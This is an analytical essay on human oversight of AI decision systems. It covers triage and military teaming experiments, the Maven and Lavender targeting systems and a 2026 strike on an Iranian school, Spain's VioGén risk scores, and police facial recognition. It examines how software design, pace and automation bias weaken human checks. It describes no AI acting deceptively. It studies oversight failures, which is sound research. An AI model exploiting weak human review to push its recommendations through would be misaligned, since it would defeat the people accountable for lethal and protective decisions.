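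All 21 participants first worked alone, then tried three team designs in random order. In one, the AI gave information and advice and the person decided. In another, the person and the AI divided the patients between them. In the third, the AI triaged all the patients, following the guidelines and values the participant had stated beforehand.

| Arrangement | Following the guidelines | Following own values (−1 to 1) | Moral burden |
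|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | −0.02 | Higher |
| AI advises | Second highest | 0.12 | Higher |
| Person and AI divide patients | Highest | −0.22 | Higher |
| AI decides on prior instructions | Not significantly better than alone | −0.14 | Lowest |

Participants' sense of control and contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between arrangements. But they found the last design less believable and liked it least, and several said they felt less involved. Their moral burden also fell, which might be welcome for an exhausted doctor but is worrying in someone who is supposed to answer for the results.

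An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged in advance which decisions followed the guidelines, and 54 percent of decisions across all rounds did. The teams did best when the person either decided with advice or shared the patients. More of the simulated patients also survived under these two designs. Practice may explain some of the improvement over working alone, because everybody did the solo round first.

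The guideline measure has a deeper problem, which Van den Bosch and colleagues partly acknowledge: it scores what the team did regardless of who controlled the decisions. A program that always agreed with the nurse would score 100 percent with nobody in control. The measure can also penalise good judgement. The nurse assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. Participants who sent a fit but severely ill patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed for someone sicker may have broken the guideline for one patient to save more people overall.

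The measure of moral control failed. Before the team rounds, participants had said whether age, sex, marital status and profession should affect a patient's priority, but their decisions bore no relation to these answers. Even in the last design, where the AI's formula included the participant's stated values, the score was slightly negative. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the abstract questions, which probably did not make people think hard about their values.

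Such answers can change a patient's care once software acts on them. The formula gave each patient one to three points for severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and social factors. A score of three meant an intensive-care bed and a score of two a ward bed. In the researchers' example, a participant answers a few yes-or-no questions before meeting the patient, and the answers favour people who are older, female, married or working in care. The patient is a single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. Severity alone would give him two points, enough for a ward bed. The adjustments for his fitness and the participant's preferences reduce his score to 1.2, and the AI sends him home.

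The design in which the person and the AI divided the patients had a partial safeguard: the AI passed patients to the person when their scores were within half a point of each other. This is close to Kozlovski's suggestion that a system should detect cases where the reasons don't settle the choice and hand them to a person. Decisions made under this design also followed the guidelines most closely, but a simulation with 21 amateurs can't establish that the safeguard was the cause.

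### Teams instead of supervisors

Dividing the patients is a simple form of human–machine teaming, which Tsamados and colleagues would put in place of supervision.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, start from a strict division of labour. People make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines do the rest, and may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. The group describes "team design patterns", which are templates for who does what and when a task changes hands.

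When a surveillance drone flying low over an area comes across civilians, people and AI can share the ethical decision in several ways. In one pattern, a person monitoring the drone notices the civilians, takes over, and decides whether a thorough search matters more than their privacy. In another, the person bans low flights over civilians before the mission. A third combines an earlier decision with a final human check. The drone might also detect that a situation is morally sensitive and call a person to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues favour settling as much as possible in advance and reserving the live link to the drone for corrections.

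They explored the idea with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with a dog-shaped robot, searching for victims of an explosion. The soldiers wanted control, but some did not want to approve many of the robot's actions, which would add to their workload. They felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of sight. In a workshop a week later, they said that robots should assist and people should remain responsible. These statements are again about an imagined future system. They help designers but don't show how the soldiers would act with a real one.

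Tsamados and colleagues call supervision "negative control", because the person acts only to correct something that has gone wrong. In a human-AI team, the person would help shape the system's behaviour throughout, which they call "positive control". One requirement for such a team is commitment, which means that members can lock in an action so that others know what to expect. For example, if a defending drone has committed to bringing its target down in a river and then turns towards houses, the operator has a clear sign of a malfunction or an attack.

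There is little evidence for teaming as a form of control. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that most research on it examines whether teams perform better, not whether people control them. They cite a review of 76 experiments, most of which took place in laboratories with simulations and games. Researchers also lack clear ways to measure whether a team behaves lawfully.

A more basic objection is that calling people and AI a "team" can obscure who decides. Responsibility in armed forces is already hard to assign. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself, and they note that sometimes no single person can bear the moral responsibility. A machine that shares tasks with several people adds a participant that cannot be held responsible.

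Design patterns are a partial answer because they specify which team member makes each moral decision more clearly than the phrase "on the loop" does. But they work only if people can separate moral tasks from other tasks, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made at launch. That is harder to claim for a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or for an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues also define moral tasks so broadly that almost any task near civilians would count. They let software support a moral decision by estimating risks and collateral damage, but rule out autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. A ranked list of crash sites arguably supports the decision and influences its outcome.

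Tsamados and colleagues' version is more vulnerable to the objection, because they reserve the term "teaming" for arrangements in which roles shift during the work. Suppose the stadium operator picks a crash site, the first net misses, and the software plots a new interception. The operator approves the new flight path without noticing that it moves the crash site to a busy road. An inquiry might find that nobody had chosen the road. The defenders could prevent this by recording every handover and requiring a named person's consent before the software changes the site. But this would slow the team, and at the most important moment the operator would again be approving a machine's proposal with only seconds to decide.

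## How targeting systems shape the decisions of their human reviewers

When the stadium operator approves a new flight path with seconds to spare, software has supplied both the proposal and the information on the display. Some critics conclude that such a person is part of the system and controls it only in name. If they are right, the system's design influences the decision even when the reviewer is alert, well trained and free to refuse. Armed forces have now used software to prepare thousands of targets for human approval, which provides some experience for testing the criticism.

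### The reviewer as a component

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that an AI-enabled weapon is a network of sensors, databases, software and people. The operator is one element of the network, and the other elements influence what the operator notices and which choices seem reasonable. Policy debates usually treat a weapon as a passive tool for its user's purposes, a view that Schwarz argues suits a rifle but not an AI-enabled weapon.

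Schwarz describes three limits on the human reviewer. The first is cognitive. People can think quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Quick thinking tends to suppress doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook missing evidence, and fast systems leave little room for slow thinking. The second limit is knowledge. An operator who receives an order from a human commander knows something of that commander's background and biases, and so may know when to object. The operator usually knows far less about where an AI system's data came from. The third limit is time. The machine works much faster than a person can deliberate, and its predictions create a sense that somebody must act on them immediately.

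Schwarz starts from the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but doubts that a process this fast and opaque can be the operator's own, as that theory requires. Schwarz also fears that people who choose among computed recommendations will gradually lose their skill at moral judgement. Schwarz argues this from philosophy and psychology, and cites no study that tracked operators' moral judgement over the years. Some of the supporting evidence is thin. For example, the finding that military personnel attribute a mind to autonomous weapons comes from a 2017 master's thesis.

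In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use. They also examined the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft and the shooting down of three airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. As designers gave more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts call the remaining role minimal but impossibly complex, because the supervisor has little to do until a fast and complicated system may have made a mistake.

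Bode and Watts argue that armed forces came to accept this reduced role for human operators as normal without announcing it, and that the habit now undercuts attempts to write a stricter standard into law. Under their own standard, operators must understand both the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must also be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of trusting it too much. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but do not expect it to solve the problem.

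These cases were chosen because something had gone badly wrong. They are good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often it fails or how often a supervisor quietly prevents a disaster.

The criticism combines four claims that could be true separately. A targeting system might select what its reviewers see, frame their options, set the pace of their work, or make it harder for them to refuse. For example, a display can hide a school even when nobody is rushed, and an army can rush reviewers who have only paper maps.

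### From sensor to strike order

The Maven Smart System is the main American software for finding and attacking targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then became the main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a target passes through the system.

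Central Command's version of the targeting system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. A user can then select the target and see which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. An algorithm ranks these options using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), the software also passes the request up the chain of command for approval. Once a commander approves, a user can order the strike in the same interface and watch the result.

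A targeting system can also include a language model. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, has answered users' questions in ordinary language, and a former Maven official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. A fixed site, such as a naval base, may already be in an intelligence database, so nobody has to spot it on video before it enters the targeting process.

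Maven is a human-in-the-loop system, and several people make decisions along this path, but most of them work on what an earlier step produced. An analyst can reject a yellow box the software has drawn, but is unlikely to notice a vehicle it failed to mark in footage nobody else will watch.

Armies buy targeting software to select what people see, so the claim that it does this is true almost by definition. Without the software, people would still see only part of what is collected. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that nobody reviewed. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. The important question is whether the software's selection leaves out more of the important material than the old one did, and CSIS gives no figures for what either misses.

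Schwarz accepts that experience might help operators to compensate for such gaps, but argues that frequent software updates prevent them from forming a reliable picture of the system. Maven does change often: the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it in 90-day cycles, with companies joining and leaving depending on whether their algorithms proved useful. Even so, soldiers noticed that one algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They behaved like people in charge of a tool, but they had the developers at hand, and a staff officer reviewing targets at night in a war may not.

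### How testing can remove disagreement

The way a display presents the options may also make one easier to choose. In the public demonstrations, once someone has picked a target, the software compares ways to strike it. Maven can also show where civilians are. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

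Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes a subtler form of framing. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators often reject correct advice, the developers change the training or how the screen presents the data, and test again. Davidovic imagines a system whose testers distrust it whenever a legitimate target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. After the developers remove the distracting image, the testers accept the advice and are right more often. By the time such a system reaches the field, its makers have adjusted it until operators agree with it.

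In Davidovic's example, the adjustment makes decisions better, so an army interested only in accuracy should welcome it. But if the next object really is a school bus, a case the tests did not include, the developers have removed the detail that would have made the operator stop. Davidovic argues from an imagined system and does not report that anyone adjusted Maven this way. The mechanism is plausible because developers adjust most displays after watching people use them, but its effect on real targeting decisions is unknown.

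### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure on Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. Many consider that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, the most efficient in American military history.

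Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one exercise in June 2023. The troops in the exercises fired at practice targets, so nobody could learn how often a real building chosen as a target would have turned out to be a clinic. The general who championed the project judged it by targeting efficiency. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold reduction was in the number of people needed to do the same work.

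Whether the 20-person cell using Maven exercises less judgement than the 2,000-person Iraq cell depends on how the larger cell spent its time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such software, staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if software let the 20 people spend all their time on analysis, they could do at most a third as much. This is only an illustration, because Cukor was speaking roughly about an era, not measuring that cell. But it suggests that Maven could remove a lot of drudgery and still leave less human thought for each target.

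### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. This does not mean that someone considered each target for 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once. If *n* teams share *N* targets over a period *T*, and each team handles one target at a time, the time available for each target is:

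*nT* / *N*

| Teams working in parallel | 1,000 targets in a day | 13,000 targets in 38 days | 1,000 decisions in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours | 6 minutes |

The last column shows the rate that Army leaders hope to reach with Maven, counting decisions to choose targets and to dismiss them. All the figures assume that the teams work 24 hours a day.

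Planners had also finalised targets for the first day's strikes in the days before the war, so *T* was longer than 24 hours for much of the list. But a target normally passes through several kinds of reviewer, and the smallest group has the least time per target. With 50 teams of analysts and five lawyers, each team would have 72 minutes per target and each lawyer about seven. A single commander who approved every target would have 86 seconds for each.

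The Pentagon has not published the number of teams, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual review time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told *Newsweek* that operators had very little time to check that a target was legitimate. The strike rate is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

It is also unclear how much the software contributed to this pace. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and an army without Maven could have received the same order. But leaders are more likely to demand 1,000 targets in a day when their staff can produce them. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

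### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children.

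The Los Angeles Times article carries a Bloomberg investigation whose sources include unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* retell the same investigation, so the number of articles that blame AI is a poor guide to how well established the claim is.

According to these officials, many small failures led to the strike. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

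Free Press Journal adds that, according to an earlier *New York Times* report, targeters used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The targeters' imagery may have been older than reported or too poor to show the playground, or they may not have recognised what it showed.

The site's record went into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of that work now took several minutes. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the personnel expected this.

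The Pentagon had also cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and it did not review the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. At ten minutes a site, one person would have needed about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, and ten people about 17 hours each. Such reviews were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

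A Palantir spokesperson said there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

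Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. None of the press accounts links Claude to the choice of the school.

The Pentagon began its investigation in March. It had released no findings by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. In July, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) relayed a CNN report that a separate intelligence review had been delayed, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress. By September, officials were saying that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections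 on 3 November, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). By the autumn, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, which raises questions of legal responsibility separate from how the software worked.

If the officials' account is right, Palantir's denial may be right too. The software could have worked as its makers intended while its users believed it was checking something it never checked. In Bode and Watts's terms, the users lacked a functional understanding of the system. The mistake also resembles an error of omission in automation bias, because staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound.

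The strike gives mixed support to the claim about selection. People had misclassified the site and left the error uncorrected for years before Maven received it. A slower process would have started from the same database, but it would have given staff hours to work on the list, and perhaps a reason to look for a more recent photograph. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" also influenced how reviewers approached the site. Someone who receives a recommended naval target on the eve of a war is likely to consider how to hit it before asking whether it is still a naval target.

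### What it costs to refuse

The claim that such systems make it difficult or risky for reviewers to reject a target has the least evidence. None of the accounts of Minab describes anyone who suffered for objecting to a target, or who wanted to object but found it difficult because of the software. Psychological research that Kahn and colleagues cite even suggests the opposite, since people generally assign less blame for harm caused by inaction than for equal harm caused by action. A reviewer who wrongly spares a target might therefore expect to be forgiven more easily than one who wrongly strikes a school. However, that research was not about officers under orders to deliver an overwhelming attack, who may see the matter differently.

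Refusing a target can take extra work, even if nobody punishes the refusal. Maven lets its users go from seeing a target to ordering a strike without changing systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work once required eight or nine systems. The 2019 note about the school was in a system outside the targeting database, so a reviewer would presumably have had to search for it while other targets waited. The reviewer could have approved the site without that search. This is an inference from how the two systems were arranged, and nobody has reported what the reviewers tried to do.

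The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would be useful evidence of whether they did more than confirm the software's work. Rejecting 300 of every 1,000 would clearly show that they did. A rate of three per 1,000 might mean they did very little, although a good list would also lead to few rejections. None of the published accounts gives the figure for Iran.

### Lavender and Gospel

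Israel's use of AI in Gaza produced a similar dispute earlier. Its army used two systems to recommend targets: Gospel, known mainly for proposing buildings, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving a strike. The army denied the account and said its systems were tools to help analysts, who had to examine each target themselves.

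If Abraham's sources were right, Lavender best illustrates Schwarz's argument. An officer cannot weigh the evidence about a person's life in 20 seconds, so the software would in effect have made the decision.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later, 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute what happened to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. On this view, commanders decided how sure the army had to be before it attacked someone, and Lavender applied their decision. Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote, rely on one journalist for it, and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper. Their account is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure, but it does not prove Abraham's sources wrong.

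The two explanations are also less opposed than they seem. A commander can set a confidence threshold only if a machine produces scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives 1,000 people scores averaging 95 percent and another 4,000 people scores averaging 80 percent, and that the scores are accurate. A high threshold admits only the first group, including about 50 people identified by mistake. A lower one admits all 5,000, including about 850 identified by mistake. Lowering the threshold therefore gives the reviewers five times as many people to check, and if the army hires no more reviewers, each person gets a fifth of the time. The commander sets the policy, but it reaches the reviewers through the software, as a longer and less accurate list.

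### The case for the systems

Defenders of these systems think critics compare them with an ideal human process that never existed. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified the target. Better information, displayed more clearly, might prevent some mistakes like that one or the *Vincennes* crew's. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement.

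That last claim most needs evidence, and CSIS supports it by describing features of the software. Some of the other benefits are easier to believe because they don't depend on the quality of anyone's judgement. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew clearly benefits if a warning reaches them before a missile does. Brennan nevertheless argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

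Defenders can also argue that targeting systems make decisions easier to review afterward. Maven can store damage assessments from after a strike with its other targeting data. With suitable logs, an army could find out who approved a target, what they looked at and how long they took, which is hard to reconstruct from telephone calls and printouts. Accountability then depends on whether the army examines those records and lets others see them.

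The defenders' most serious argument is that human policy causes most of the harm. At Minab, people kept the outdated record, ordered the rapid assault and cut the civilian-protection staff. Lewis's experience partly supports this argument. He thinks civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that checking the result afterwards matters most, whoever made the decision. But he also warns that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error. A false assumption that once led to a few wrong targets a day could then lead to far more before anyone noticed.

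### Separating the system from the policy

An army could test much of this in an exercise. It could give comparable teams the same 200 target files, 20 of which describe a site that has since become a school or a clinic. All teams would see the same data and follow the same rules of engagement, but only half would see the software's recommendations. Within each half, some teams would have ten minutes per file and others one minute. The army would count how many of the 20 flawed files each team caught and how many of the 180 sound ones it wrongly rejected.

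| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Teams with recommendations catch fewer flawed files at both speeds | The system's influence on judgement |
| Teams with one minute catch fewer, with or without recommendations | The pace that commanders set |
| Only hurried teams with recommendations catch fewer | The two in combination |
| Every team misses most of them | The data in the files |

Most laboratory studies of deference to AI advice vary only the advice. This test would also vary the reviewers' orders, which is necessary to tell whether the software or the command is to blame. The flawed files in the exercises would need to be hard to recognise, because reviewers who know that one file in ten is deliberately flawed will read more carefully than they would in a war.

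Records from real operations could provide a second test. When a commander lowers a confidence threshold, weaker candidates join the list, and reviewers who are checking the names should reject a larger share of them. In the invented example, the proportion of mistaken names rises from 5 to 17 percent. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes and reject nobody else would go from rejecting 2.5 percent of the list to rejecting 8.5 percent. If their rejection rate stayed at 2.5 percent, they would be letting through most of the extra mistakes, even if the rules of engagement required human approval. Investigators would then have to look at how much time reviewers had for each name to find out whether they had stopped checking or had never had time to check.

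In the Minab case, investigators could establish whether Maven displayed the age of the site's record, whether any reviewer opened a recent image, and how many minutes passed between the recommendation and the approval. They could also check how many other outdated records in the same database had passed earlier, slower reviews. If most had, the old process was no better at catching them, and the main fault was in the data. If analysts had usually caught such records when they had hours to work on a list, the faster process probably removed a check that used to save lives.

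## Human oversight of police and border systems

Outsiders don't know how many proposed targets the military's reviewers rejected in Iran. For some of their own systems, police forces have published how often officers overrule the software, and sometimes how often it was wrong. One of these systems, Spain's VioGén, helps police decide how much protection to give a woman who has reported a violent partner. Kozlovski classes it as a decision-support system, alongside Lavender and Maven.

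### A risk score for a woman who reports violence

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. By January 2022 the system held 673,912 cases, and police were actively supervising 69,391 of them. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) follows a case through the system.

When a woman files a complaint, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators on a form as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into one of five levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. An earlier version gave extra weight to 13 indicators, such as death threats and the woman's own belief that the man might kill her. That version's scale ran to about 77 points, and a case needed more than 21.9 to count as medium risk. Since 2019 a parallel calculation has estimated the risk of homicide.

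The risk level triggers protection measures and sets the date of the next assessment, within 72 hours for extreme risk and after 60 days for low risk. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

The developers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore reflects a decision about police staffing as well as a prediction, and an officer who reads it only as a prediction will be too reassured. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were in the lowest two levels.

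Officers leave the level unchanged about 95 percent of the time. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 source. Ten years later, officials gave the same figure to the *New York Times* for an investigation that appears in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' habits had barely changed in that time or nobody had recalculated the figure.

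Eticas may be right to conclude that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence for it. Officers have just supplied the answers behind the score, so they should usually agree with it. They also can't lower a level, so an officer who thought half the scores were too high would still accept all of them.

According to the ministry, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Partners or former partners killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, and ABC News later put the total at 274. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the *New York Times* found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

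Those 55 deaths show that a low score can be badly wrong, but most women assessed have low scores. If the 2021 distribution is a fair guide, the 13 percent of cases at medium risk or above accounted for 44 percent of the reviewed killings. A woman in that group was roughly five times as likely to be killed as one at the lower levels, even though she should have had more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings come from other years, but it suggests that the scores contain useful information. Officers would still have found it hard to spot underestimated danger in 2021, when there were about 60,500 active cases at the lowest two levels.

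AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had training in gender-based violence and that some relied blindly on the algorithm's result. Some victims' organisations think a low score makes no sense for any woman who has gone to the police, since her abuser may take her report as a challenge. A revised version, VioGén 2, dropped the "unappreciated" risk level in 2025. This removes a misleading label but doesn't help officers identify which of the women rated low-risk are in danger.

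Spain's Interior Ministry never gave Eticas the data behind VioGén, so the auditors worked from public homicide records and interviews. In Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80 percent of the women interviewed reported problems and 35 percent knew their risk score. Such interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. Most published studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it.

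### From alert to stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. When the software finds a possible match, it alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures. If the operator finds the match credible, nearby officers stop the person and check their identity.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed six test deployments that began in June 2018 and analysed 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 alerts and accepted 26, but four of the people officers wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom eight were correctly matched to the watchlist and 14 were not.

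Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports very different Metropolitan Police figures for September 2024 to September 2025: 962 arrests and ten false alerts.

| | Six trials, 2018–19 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 30 | 10 |
| No stop | 16 | 4 |
| Officers approached the wrong person | 14 | 6 |
| Correct alerts | 8 confirmed | 962 arrests |

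The figure of 30 in the first column is correct only if operators were right to reject all 16 alerts, which nobody checked. If they were right, they caught about half of the false alerts. In the later period, four of the ten people wrongly flagged avoided a stop. Ten cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they don't suggest that operators got better at spotting errors. The decline in wrongful stops seems to be mainly due to the software, which now produces far fewer false alerts for each correct one.

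The second human check, by an officer on the street, works better. None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. The officer can ask for a name and identity documents, while the operator has only the two pictures that produced the alert. This fits the experiments on AI advice, where people resisted errors best when they had independent evidence. But by then the wrongly flagged person has had to account for themselves to the police.

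Fussey and Murray also found inconsistent checking and a "presumption to intervene". Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, explain how such a presumption could arise. In ordinary policing, an officer recognises someone and becomes suspicious. With facial recognition, suspicion begins with the computer, which suggests that someone on the watchlist is nearby, and the officer interprets that suggestion. They add that officers' willingness to intervene rises and falls with the number of alerts, which depends on how someone has configured the software.

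Comparing faces can't show an officer that the watchlist is outdated. In the London trials the system flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list.

The force usually reports its errors as a share of faces scanned, which describes the risk to a passer-by. That share was 0.0003 percent in the year to September 2025. An operator needs to know what share of alerts are false, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false. When the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations, the only alert was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

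Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said in a report, quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the proportion of Black people among those who walked past the cameras. If it was half, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18. If it was about one in seven, as in London as a whole, the chance would be below one in 100,000.

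Police more often search for a face after a crime, by comparing an image from a source such as CCTV with custody photographs. British forces make more than 300,000 such searches a year. The result is only a lead that investigators must corroborate, but HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a release from the police inspectorate, reports that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand this. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as identification evidence, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 percent of eligible users answered, so the shares among all users may differ.

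ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, also divides decisions between software and officials. Under its 2018 regulation, software checks each application against databases and risk indicators and grants it automatically if there is no match. Otherwise an official must assess the application and may not refuse it solely because it matched a risk indicator. Officials can therefore correct an unfounded suspicion, but they never see a dangerous applicant whom the software missed. VioGén's officers can add protection but not remove it, so they can correct only the opposite error, when the software underestimates a risk.

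### Green's case against oversight rules

The usual legal response to such systems is to require a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that do so and argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require. Green also argues that the promise of checking makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

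Green's first claim has broad experimental support, though some of it concerns a slightly different question. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The loss appeared in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person. But a police force may not know in advance which of the two is better, and it may accept slightly lower average accuracy if the human prevents the worst mistakes, which the review doesn't rule out.

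Spanish law illustrates the second claim. A 2015 law sets governance requirements, including auditing, for automated actions by public bodies, but only where no human is involved. An officer confirms each VioGén score, so the requirements don't apply, even if officers almost never change the scores. Wilson and colleagues see the same problem in the EU's general data protection law, which reserves some protections for decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency can reduce its legal duties by adding a person, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

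Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then need a democratic process for reviewing and approving the justification. In London, the police would need to show both that the rate of false alerts is low and how many false alerts their operators catch.

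One reply is that the proof may be impossible to get, since researchers cited by Eticas say nobody could ethically withhold VioGén's protection from a control group of women. This makes it very hard to evaluate the whole system, but it is less of an obstacle to testing the officers. The ministry could give them old case files with known outcomes, alter some of the scores, and count how often the officers noticed the changes.

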